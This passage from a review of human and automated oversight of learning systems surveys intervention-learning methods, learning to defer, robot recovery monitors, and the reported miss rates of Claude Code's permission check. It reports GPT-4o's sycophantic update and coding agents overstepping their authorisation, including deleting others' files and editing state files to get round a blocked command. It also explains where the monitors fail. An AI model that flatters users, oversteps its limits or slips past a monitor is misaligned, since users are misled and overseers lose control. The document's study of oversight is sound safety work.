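The methods described so far either treat a step without an intervention as approval or ignore it. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) instead models when people intervene. In its example, a kitchen robot's arm moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. A person is more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because more is at stake. She also has to decide before the robot acts, so her decision depends on what she expects it to do.

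In their model, the corrector compares the value of her own action with the value of the action she expects from the robot, and then subtracts *c*, the effort of taking over:

*chance of intervention = Φ(value of her action − value of expected robot action − c)*

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at zero, 16% at −1 and 98% at 2. The table shows the result for invented values.

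| How much better her action is | Chance she intervenes, low effort (c = 1) | Chance she intervenes, high effort (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No better | 16% | 0.1% |
| 1 point | 50% | 2% |
| 3 points | 98% | 50% |

When taking over from the robot is easy, the corrector would let a serious mistake pass only 2% of the time, so her silence nearly rules one out. Her silence is much weaker evidence against a small mistake, which she would let pass half the time. When taking over is hard, she would let even a serious mistake pass half the time. Her silence is therefore always some evidence that the robot did well, but it is weaker evidence when objecting is harder.

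MILE trains two networks together. One is the robot's policy, and the other, the "mental model", estimates what the corrector expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both so that the formula predicts when she stepped in and when she didn't. It also teaches the policy to copy her corrections. The developers discard the mental model after training.

MILE taught a real robot arm to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole, reaching 80% success after four rounds of three supervised attempts each. The other imitation methods barely improved on the starting policy. In a study with ten people, MILE also predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network did.

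The simulated results are less convincing, because the simulated people decided when to intervene according to MILE's own formula. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the formula uses only the current state, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers, which real people seem to do often. It also assumes that people predict the robot's actions accurately. Someone who trusts the robot too much will expect a good action and stay silent, and MILE will tend to treat that silence as evidence that the action was good.

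### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

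User ratings can miss flattery because people who enjoy it will not give it a thumbs-down. Even a million such ratings will not cancel out the error, since these users all make the same mistake. A person may also rate an answer highly today and regret following its advice a month later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a 2025 forum post, reproduces OpenAI's first note on the problem, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

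Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI released it based on those users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call". The users who tried the model were much like the people whose preferences had helped to train it, so their approval had the same weakness as the training feedback.

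| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | The rollout begins |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | It starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The reversal was complete about five days after the rollout began. OpenAI could act that quickly, for a product of this size, because it still had the earlier model. Restoring that model removed the bad training, but people had already received the newer model's advice.

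The ratings' contribution remains uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. The case is stronger evidence that flawed measurements can lead a company to overrule a correct human warning than it is of any single reward signal's effect.

### Trust, delay and worse data

Missed and mistaken corrections could reinforce one another over many updates. As a policy improves, the corrector sees fewer mistakes and trusts it more, so she intervenes later and misses more. The next policy then learns from worse data. Researchers have measured some of these steps, but not all.

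| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A better policy makes fewer visible mistakes | Measured in a learning loop: in Pong, attempted catastrophes fell from one observation in 166 to about one in 100,000 |
| Fewer mistakes make people less watchful | Measured in research on automation, but not through successive updates of a learning system |
| More trust leads to later interventions | Plausible, but the driving study of late correctors told people to tolerate more as the policy improved |
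| Later interventions train a worse policy | Measured in one simulation with a programmed corrector, where reward fell by about a fifth |
| The whole chain repeats and grows | Apparently not measured |

Mistakes may well limit their own spread when they are easy to see. If late corrections make the car weave, the corrector will trust it less and intervene sooner, and the data will improve. This recovery doesn't happen with mistakes she doesn't notice. If the car passes too close to cyclists on its far side, she will think it is driving as well as ever, and each uneventful trip will give her another reason to relax.

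## Calling the human only when needed

A corrector who watches hours of good driving will become less attentive, so one remedy is to stop asking her to watch. In machine-gated oversight, the system estimates at each step how unfamiliar or risky its situation is, and calls her when the estimate passes a threshold. Between calls, she can do other work.

Calls have a cost of their own. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, point out that each one interrupts the person's other work and takes time to switch control, on top of the time she spends correcting. In a second paper they define the burden on the supervisor as

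*burden = number of calls × (switching time + time in control per call)*

If switching takes 10 steps per call, 20 calls of five steps each take 300 steps in total, while one call of 100 steps takes 110. A good gate therefore calls the person rarely and lets them finish the job.

### Novelty, risk and a budget

That second paper, *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), combines two tests. The novelty test uses several policies, each trained on a different random sample of the supervisor's demonstrations. The policies produce similar actions in familiar situations and more varied ones in unfamiliar situations, so the test uses the variance of their actions as the novelty score.

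A robot can also fail in a familiar situation, such as when it lowers a ring over a peg with little clearance. For the risk test, a network estimates the chance that the current policy will reach its goal from the robot's present state, giving less weight to later success. Risk is one minus that estimate.

The person gets control if either score passes its threshold. The robot gets it back only when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median for the states it has visited. This stricter condition keeps control from repeatedly switching back and forth.

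The user chooses a budget, such as 1% of steps, instead of setting thresholds by hand. The software then sets each threshold so that 1% of the states visited so far would exceed it. In the main experiment, novelty triggered a switch on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

A budget like this limits the supervisor's work but not the danger. If 5% of states are dangerous, the gate may let many of them pass without a call. If the policy becomes nearly perfect, the gate will still call the supervisor for the policy's worst 1% of states.

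In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm threaded a ring over a peg. The table gives averages per successful training attempt and the trained policy's success rate without help. LazyDAgger builds on SafeDAgger, an earlier machine-gated method.

| Method | Who decides | Calls | Steps under human control | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Machine | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
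| LazyDAgger | Machine | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Machine | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

When either of its two tests was removed, ThriftyDAgger's success rate fell to 49%. ThriftyDAgger called the human less often than the other methods but kept the person in control for more than twice as long. By the burden formula, it burdens the supervisor less than HG-DAgger only if a switch takes more than about 38 steps. But the formula leaves out time spent watching, which is HG-DAgger's main burden on the supervisor. The extra human steps also provided extra training data, so the timing of the calls may not explain the whole gain.

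In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game between calls. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 with LazyDAgger, and participants found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21. With HG-DAgger, participants skipped the game to watch all three robots, which completed only 5.1 tasks. This is good evidence that calling people when needed can work better than asking them to watch several robots at once. However, a robot that needed help stood still until the participant got to it.

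Later work found weaknesses in the novelty test. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) describe a simulated drive in which the car in front suddenly turned right. The expert would have stepped in, but a gate based on disagreement between policies did not call the expert because the policies agreed. The same kind of gate did call the expert on a curve that the learner could already handle.

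Their alternative, AIM, learns to predict when the expert would intervene. It trains a network to score the expert's actions at −1 and the learner's actions at +1 where they clearly differ from the expert's. Training also passes these scores back to earlier steps, so the gate can call the expert before the mistake. With 2,000 steps of expert attention, AIM's policy succeeded in 82% of drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger, 61% for HG-DAgger and 84% for the expert. The expert was a trained program that Cai and colleagues assume to be correct, so the result is little evidence of how well a person would answer the calls. The 2026 successor to *UniIntervene* also has software make most of the corrections and keeps the person as an outside safety override.

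### A proof that asking can be enough

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, a learner can call the human less and less often and still be safe. The experiments above can't show whether this is possible.

In their model, the learner sees a situation in each round and either acts or asks a supervisor, whom they call a mentor. Each action has a *payoff*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened yet. The learner never observes payoffs and learns only from the supervisor's answers. Its objective is the product of the payoffs, which is the chance of getting through all the rounds:

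*overall safety = payoff in round 1 × payoff in round 2 × … × payoff in round T*

Small risks in each round reduce a product of probabilities much more than they reduce an average. A learner with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. *Regret* is the supervisor's overall safety minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, while the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question also approaches zero.

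They first prove that this is impossible in general, even with a supervisor who never makes a mistake. Suppose situations are points on a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help with the other sections. A learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds leaves at least 90% of the sections unexplored and has to guess there, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Even if each wrong choice has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, the chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

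Two conditions rule out such cases. First, the supervisor's rule must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. "Brake if the car is closer to the edge than some distance" is a simple class, because each answer narrows down one number. The usual measure of a class's complexity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class has a rule for every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for the braking rule and infinite in the impossible case. The proof works if the VC dimension is finite and the situations don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. It also works for situations in any order if a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite.

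The second condition is *local generalisation*. What the supervisor did in a similar situation must be almost as safe here as what she would do here:

*loss in safety from reusing her answer ≤ L × distance between the two situations*

The learner doesn't need to know the constant *L*. If she braked 52 centimetres from the edge, braking at 50 can't be much worse than whatever she would do at that distance.

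The algorithm works like this:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate rule and uses the weights to propose an action.
2. On a small random share of rounds it asks the supervisor and lowers the weights of rules that disagree with her.
3. It looks for the nearest earlier situation in which she chose the proposed action.
4. If that situation is too far away, it asks her. Otherwise it acts.

The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the distance check limits the risk each mistake adds. If one number describes the situation, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the learner would make about 100 mistakes in a million rounds. Each would add a risk of 1 in 10,000, for a total added risk of 1%. The learner would ask roughly 100,000 questions, or one in every ten rounds. Over a trillion rounds, the total added risk falls to 0.01% and the share of rounds with a question falls to 1%.

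Progress is far slower when the situation takes more numbers to describe. With *n* numbers, the bound on regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on the share of questions shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)).

| Numbers describing the situation | Growth in rounds needed to halve the regret bound | Growth in rounds needed to halve the question bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3 | 128 times | 16,384 times |
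| 10 | 2.1 million times | 4.4 trillion times |

The driving simulator in the AIM tests describes each situation with 259 numbers. The theorem shows that learning by asking is possible in principle, but it does not guarantee usefully fewer questions to the human unless a few features capture what matters.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to worlds where an action can make other states permanently unreachable. In these worlds, the learner also earns nearly as much reward as the supervisor. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

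### What the proof assumes about the supervisor

The theorem compares the learner only with the supervisor, so it doesn't require her to be right. If she has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, a learner that matches her exactly has zero regret but a 63% chance of catastrophe within 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore want a supervisor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no such person exists.

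She must also follow a fixed rule, which excludes anyone whose standards change from day to day or slip as she tires.

The human's answer must also arrive before the learner acts. In the model, the round waits however long she takes, but the learning car would need each answer within a twentieth of a second. The proof therefore applies much better to a coding agent that can pause for approval than to a moving car. Even for the coding agent, it doesn't account for a queue of requests or an inattentive reviewer.

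### Learning to defer

Neither ThriftyDAgger nor the theorem estimates whether the person will do better than the machine. *Learning to defer* makes that comparison. A classifier gives an answer, and a second model, the gate, decides whether to use it or pass the case to a human expert. Training minimises the errors of the pair:

*expected error = chance of keeping the case × machine's error + chance of deferring × person's error*

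If the machine has a 30% chance of being wrong about a scan, the gate should defer to an expert with a 10% error rate but not to one with a 40% error rate.

Most of these methods assume that the expert's accuracy is constant and that her answer is immediate and final. Two papers from October 2026 relax some of these assumptions. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), cases wait in a queue for the experts, so deferring a case can also delay the feedback that the system learns from. The best threshold for deferring therefore changes with the backlog. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes a system that learns to correct each expert's answers while it learns which answers are worth requesting. It assumes that, for each expert, one fixed rule gives the best corrections. This would fail for someone whose errors change during a shift, unless the system's inputs tracked her tiredness.

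Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model that change directly. In their method, FALCON, the expert's accuracy depends on how many cases she has judged in the session. It rises during a warm-up and then declines:

*warm-up: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (cases judged / cases needed to reach peak)²*

*decline: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k × (cases judged − midpoint)))*

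Here *k* sets how steep the decline is. The table uses one of their example settings for a session of 200 cases, with a start of 90%, a peak of 100% and a floor of 70%.

| Cases judged | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 50 | 98% | 2% |
| 75 | 85% | 15% |
| 100 | 72% | 28% |

Each case sent to the expert moves her along this curve, so a deferral now affects her accuracy later. The gate therefore has to plan ahead, so Zhang and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning. Its inputs are the image and the expert's workload so far, and it receives a reward for each correct final answer. They also set upper and lower limits on the expert's share of cases, with a training penalty that grows whenever the gate sends her too many or too few. To have the machine handle about 40% of cases, they set her limits at 55% and 65%.

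The experiment compared FALCON with four other methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The scores below summarise accuracy across every division of the work, from all human to all machine. Every method had trained on the fatigue pattern it faced in the test.

| Simulated expert | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Tires normally | 76.9 | 73.1 |
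| Tires rapidly | 72.4 | 67.4 |

FALCON's advantage grows as the expert tires, as expected if it is responding to the expert's decline. When fatigue patterns varied at random, FALCON led by 0.9 to 3.0 points on four image collections.

All the human fatigue was simulated, using the same kind of curve that Zhang and colleagues had used to train the gate. In the main CIFAR-100 tests, accuracy fell within a session from a peak of 80–100% towards a floor of 40–50%. FALCON also did best with a curve from a study of mammogram readers, whose correct recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. That curve is much gentler than the CIFAR-100 ones, though, and the expert was still simulated. The fatigue model also leaves out rest within a session and treats every case as equally tiring. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) used mood and fatigue to choose which annotator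 should label each item, and got fewer labelling errors, also with simulated people.

### Dangers that trigger no call

A person who watches the car can notice a danger that the software has missed. If a machine gate decides when to call her, she never sees the dangers it fails to flag. Suppose the gate flags 90% of dangers and she responds correctly to 80% of its calls. Together they handle 72% of dangers, fewer than the 80% she would handle by watching constantly if she stayed equally alert. To break even, she would have to respond correctly to 89% of the calls, so the gate has to improve her responses as well as reduce her workload.

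When the gate misses a danger, the human makes no correction, so nothing shows that the gate was wrong. Policies trained on the same demonstrations can share a mistake, and their agreement gives a low novelty score. ThriftyDAgger's risk test can't catch such a mistake if the harm doesn't stop the robot from finishing its task, as when a car passes too close to a cyclist but still reaches its destination.

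A robot can adjust its threshold for calling the human to track sensitivity, the share of its failures for which it asks for help. *ASkDAgger*, a machine-gated method in which the robot also shows the person what it plans to do, can work this way. Sensitivity is a better target than a fixed number of calls, but the software can count only the failures that someone has found.

Random checks help to find dangers that the gate doesn't flag. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues already includes some, since it occasionally asks the human for help when nothing looks unfamiliar. Suppose one unflagged state in 1,000 is dangerous, and the supervisor checks a random 1% of a million unflagged states. She will look at 10,000 and find about ten dangers. Those ten are enough to show that the gate has a problem and to start correcting it, but about 990 other dangers will have gone through.

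### Calling someone who is out of practice

If a gate works well, the supervisor gets few calls and does something else between them. When a call comes, she has to take over a difficult case without having seen how it developed. The burden formula treats switching time as constant, but it probably grows as calls become rarer.

For the drifting car, even a gate that called the supervisor at the first wrong command would often be too late. The supervisor would have 1.75 seconds, and drivers busy with another task take longer than that on average to respond to even an urgent alert. The gate would have to predict the mistake before the car made it, as AIM is designed to do.

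An expert who is rarely called also gets less practice. On the FALCON curve in the table, an expert who gets three cases in a session improves only from 90% to 91%, while one who gets ten reaches her peak. The lower limit on her workload can keep her in practice within a session, though it also sends her cases that the machine could have handled. A few practice cases at the start of a shift might do the same with less extra work. Because the curve starts afresh each session, it doesn't show whether either remedy would preserve her skill over a year of rare calls.

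ThriftyDAgger's user study is the best evidence against this objection, since people who left a card game to help the robots did better than people who had watched the robots throughout. But the sessions lasted only 350 steps, too short for anyone to lose a skill, and the robots waited for the person to take over.

Sometimes no human is available to call. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) note that a capable mentor can be too costly or impractical when there are many systems, and they study a learner that does nothing in unfamiliar situations instead of asking for help. Their proof assumes that doing nothing is always safe, which is reasonable for a robot arm that can hold still but not for a car halfway round a bend.

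## Automatic monitors, pauses and safe fallbacks

When people can't respond in time, designers can give the corrector's job to faster software or arrange the work so that a slow human response still prevents harm. The learned monitor in the Atari experiment could only block or replace a bad action. Newer monitors for robots also plan how the robot can recover.

### Predicting that a robot is stuck

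*UniIntervene* starts from the view that most takeovers in robot training don't prevent an accident. They end a stretch in which the robot is getting nowhere. Its software looks for such stretches and tries to end them without a person:

1. Before training, a scoring network learns from recorded successes and failures to rate how far along the task the robot is. The midpoint of a successful recording counts as 0.5, and every moment of a failed one counts as 0.
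2. While the robot practises, a second network predicts what the scene will look like after the next action and estimates the score of that predicted scene.
3. The software compares the gains in score over the last eight steps with an expected gain of 0.005 per step. A single low score isn't enough, because scores often dip during normal contact or regrasping.
4. If progress falls short, the software searches a memory of 120 to 240 recorded moments for the one most like the present. Its goal becomes a better state that the robot reached later in that recording.
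5. A recovery policy, trained to copy recorded recoveries, produces eight movements towards the goal. The robot carries them out, and they join its training data.

The third step uses this formula:

*risk = (1 − current score) × weighted sum of (0.005 − gain in score)*

The latest step has full weight, and each earlier step has 10% less weight than the one after it. A robot whose score has been stuck at 0.3 for eight steps has a risk of about 0.02. If its score had instead risen by 0.01 per step to reach 0.3, the risk would be about −0.02. The published threshold works out to zero, so the software intervenes only in the first case.

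When the researchers added UniIntervene to HIL-SERL on five real tasks, average success rose from 81% to 88%, and the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. The gain in success could be due to chance, since it amounts to seven more successes in 100 attempts. The fall in human control is much larger and appeared in all five tasks. A person still has to watch for unsafe movements, because the software detects only a lack of progress.

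### Training from one demonstration

AutoSERL, the system that Liu and colleagues built to replace human takeovers, needs no learned trigger. A person records one successful attempt and marks two points on it: a safe place to retreat to, and the point where the held object makes stable contact with its target. Simple geometry does the rest:

- If the gripper strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant stretch of the recording, the software guides it back to within 5 millimetres. It does this only if the nearest recorded point lies ahead, so that it never drags the robot backwards.
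- If the gripper gets stuck near the target for 20 steps, the software moves it to the safe point and replays the recorded approach.
- Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the software stops helping for good.

The robots learned six tasks, such as inserting a plug and opening a drawer, well enough to succeed in 50 out of 50 attempts. Training took 154 minutes in total, compared with 237 for HIL-SERL, and nobody had to take over. A person still labelled each attempt as a success or failure, and every attempt started from the same position.

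When the software kept helping on the drawer task, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. This looks like the opposite of the Pong result, where the blocking had to be permanent. The likely reason for the difference is that a robot that has learned to open a drawer keeps earning the reward, which maintains the skill, while the Pong learner stopped receiving penalties.

### Choosing among three controllers

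UniIntervene learns when to step in before the robot starts training, and never revises it. AutoSERL follows fixed rules. Either can end up giving help that the robot no longer needs, or the wrong kind. *UniIntervene++* learns how to share out control while the robot trains. At each decision it picks one of three controllers:

- the policy that the robot is learning
- trajectory correction, which steers the gripper to a reachable point on a recorded successful attempt
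- a program written for the task, which estimates where the objects are and combines ready-made movements such as reaching and gripping

The chosen controller runs until it finishes or uses up its allotted time. The software that chose it then receives the task reward, minus penalties for using help and for taking long. It uses a form of Q-learning to learn from these results which controller has the highest expected value in each situation. The policy also trains on the helpers' movements.

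Software like this could keep choosing a reliable helper and never detect that the policy had improved. UniIntervene++ therefore withdraws the help at regular intervals. It lengthens the unassisted periods if the robot keeps pace with the recorded demonstration and stays close to its path several times in a row, and shortens them if the robot strays too far.

The developers tested all four methods on five real tasks, with 60 attempts per task.

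| Method | Success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

AutoSERL did much worse here than in its own paper. In one attempt, the gripper closed without catching the ring it was supposed to move. AutoSERL returned the arm to the recorded path and carried on with nothing in the gripper, while UniIntervene++ reopened the gripper and tried again.

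Under UniIntervene++, software helpers and people together controlled the robot for 56% of the training steps, and almost all of this correction came from the software. On the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

The written program mattered more than trajectory correction. On the two tasks the researchers used for this comparison, the robot still succeeded about half the time without trajectory correction, but never without the program. Someone has to write that program for each kind of task, and the 0.8% doesn't include this labour. Some of the human effort has moved from the training session to the preparation, where nobody has to react within a second.

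### The automatic check in Claude Code

A coding agent's monitor has an easier job in one respect, because it can read a command before the command runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a check that replaces most permission prompts with the judgement of a second language model. An action goes through these steps:

1. The user's own rules allow or forbid some actions outright.
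2. Reading files and editing files inside the project folder usually go ahead unchecked.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the model, which gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If it flags the action, it looks again and reasons before it decides.

In Anthropic's tests, the second look cut the share of harmless actions that were blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overstepping actions that were missed from 6.6% to 17%.

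The model receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and a file of standing project instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it otherwise wouldn't, or the results of commands, because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. Without those results, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the model has no way to distinguish an ID the agent found in a list of the user's jobs from one it made up.

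Anthropic's current documentation lists many actions that the check blocks by default, including sending sensitive data outside the company, mass-deleting cloud storage, releasing software to customers and overwriting the shared history of a code repository. The agent receives the reason for a block and can try another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and automatic checking resumes once the user approves an action.

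If the check returns no verdict, the action doesn't run. In the March version, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit on blocked actions. The current version skips the blocked action and lets the agent continue.

The fallback is manual approval, and in Anthropic's experiment, paid testers reviewing commands this way let most of the dangerous ones through. Reviewers may look more closely at a prompt that follows three blocks than at a routine one, but the experiment didn't test that.

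### Why the miss rates differ so much

Anthropic reports that the check did far better than the paid testers, and that its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. But *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a miss rate of 81% on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks.

In those tasks, the user's aim is clear but the limits are not. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun of the tasks on newer software. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the check approves, although the benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own.

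| Test of Claude Code's check | Unauthorised actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% | 0.4%, from 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Ji and colleagues: all actions in the ambiguous tasks | 81% | Not given |
| Ji and colleagues: only actions the check examined | 70.3% | 31.9% |
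| Yang and colleagues: the same tasks, rerun | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues: recorded actions, limits stated | 8% | 2% |

Part of the 81% comes from actions the check never examined. More than a third of the 253 actions in the first stress test were edits to project files, which go ahead unchecked.

Most of the remaining difference comes from what counts as a mistake. Anthropic's sets contain actions that look dangerous in themselves, such as leaking data, or that somebody had objected to. In the ambiguous tasks, an action could be wrong because it broke a rule that was missing from the check's input. Yang and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that 132 of 143 unauthorised actions broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier commands, so even a check that read both perfectly could not have identified those actions reliably.

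The 81% therefore measures how the check handled unstated limits in one set of tasks, while the company's figures measure how it handled more recognisable dangers. The miss rate in everyday work depends on how often users leave their limits unstated, so neither figure measures it.

The rerun also covered few actions, because Claude Code proposed only 24 unauthorised ones. When the researchers submitted the same 24 three times, the check missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so its judgements, like those of the human supervisors, were not always consistent.

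Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the judge reduced misses from 10 to 1 but raised wrongful blocks from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 acceptable actions. Misses fell only because the model refused every request for a second look, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

A sentence stating the limits worked much better. On the recorded actions, it cut Claude Code's misses from 67% to 8% and its wrongful blocks from 42% to 2%. When the three agents redid the tasks with that sentence in the request, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. The sentence contains the same rules as the answer key, so these results are close to the best case. Still, the user writes it before the work starts, with no deadline and no stream of prompts to review.

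Users also have information that the check lacks, such as whose files they meant. That is a good reason to keep a person in charge of the riskiest actions, provided the person reads them. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he goes back to checking each call by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure.

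### Errors that a monitor takes from its labels

A monitor misses the problems its labellers miss, and UniIntervene can miss problems even if every label is correct. Its scoring network learns from recordings of successful and failed attempts. A program then marks the moments where the score stalls or drops, and the trigger learns from those marks. If a robot drags a towel through a puddle and then folds it neatly, the score can rise throughout, because the labels record whether the attempt succeeded, not whether it caused damage.

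Human labels can also make a monitor's test results look too good. Anthropic's 52 real cases come from sessions in which an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out actions that nobody noticed. Suppose agents overstep 100 times and people notice 60. If the monitor catches 83% of the noticed cases but only 40% of the others, it misses 34% of all cases, while a test on the noticed cases gives a miss rate of 17%. To find the cases that people didn't notice, someone would have to examine a random sample of the actions that the monitor allowed.

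### Giving a slow reviewer more time

Holding an action until someone has reviewed it removes the reviewer's deadline, but the agent may have to wait. Vorwerck describes an agent at Nuro that started at 10 p.m., worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning. If it had needed an approval at 11 p.m., it would probably have spent the rest of the night idle. Holding only a few kinds of action reduces the waiting. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, for example, set the automatic check not to approve messages to other people.

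An action can also become unsafe while it is on hold. A folder that was safe to delete at nine in the morning may contain a colleague's work by five. The software should therefore recheck the conditions just before running the action.

When an action can't wait, it may be possible to slow everything down, as Saunders and colleagues did with their Atari games. If the learning car drifted at half the speed, its corrector would have at least 3.5 seconds instead of 1.75. If correctors reacted as quickly as the young drivers in Körber's experiment, about 85% of corrections would arrive in time, up from 19%. But training would take longer, and what the car learns about steering at low speed may not hold at high speed. Driving slowly on a motorway is also dangerous because other traffic won't slow down.

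Making actions reversible lets the reviewer come even later. Claude Code lets agents edit project files unchecked because the user can see the changes in the version history and undo them. The stress test exposed a weakness in this reasoning. In the file clean-up tasks, agents that couldn't find the expected command often edited the files that record the system's state, which had the same effect as the command. The miss rate on those tasks was 92.9%. Undoing an edit also doesn't undo all its possible consequences, such as a leaked password.

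Backups take up storage, and they help only if someone notices the damage before the backups expire. In a learning loop, engineers also have to restore the earlier policy and remove the bad examples from the training data. Otherwise the policy may learn the same mistake again in the next update.

Releasing updates in stages limits how many people a bad update can reach. Anthropic made its automatic check the default for individuals and small teams first, and gave administrators at large companies more time to review it. UniIntervene++ similarly lengthens the robot's unassisted periods during training after good results.

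Staged releases delay good updates, and small stages often miss rare faults. If an update causes serious harm in one conversation in 100,000, a first stage of 20,000 conversations has an 82% chance of showing no cases. A full release with 100 million conversations would produce about 1,000 such cases. Staging also fails if the first users like the fault, as early users of the flattering GPT-4o update seemed to.

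### Stopping when no answer comes

All these designs need a rule for what happens if the reviewer never replies. The usual rule is to stop, or at least not take the action. This suits a robot arm above an empty table, but work is lost whenever a reviewer is slow or a network connection fails.

Stopping can be more dangerous than continuing. A car that halts on a railway crossing may be hit by a train, and a drone that switches off its motors in flight will fall. A robot arm that freezes while holding a hot pan leaves someone else to deal with the pan. Similarly, if a software agent stops halfway through moving a customer database, some records may be in the old system and some in the new, and neither system will work properly.

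A safe fallback is therefore often an action that the system has to be able to complete, such as pulling over or undoing the half-finished move. It also takes time:

*longest wait for an answer = time before the harm − time the fallback needs*

Suppose a delivery robot will reach the edge of a loading dock in ten seconds and needs three seconds to brake. It can wait up to seven seconds for a person to respond, and must then brake by itself. Uber's test car in Tempe held back hard braking and relied on the operator, with no rule for braking by itself when time ran out.

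Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires something like a safe fallback for high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure.

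Those last words matter for something like a water supply, where cutting the power could do more harm than the fault. But Article 14 sets no reaction time, and a stop button may be useless if the harm happens within half a second. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

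These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The table compares the designs by how quickly a person has to respond.

| Design | Response time needed from a person | Errors it catches | How it fails |
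|---|---|---|---|
| UniIntervene | None when the robot is stuck; seconds when it is unsafe | Stalled or declining progress | Misses harm that doesn't slow the task |
| AutoSERL | None for routine corrections | Straying from the recording, getting stuck near the target | Can't handle failures unlike the recording |
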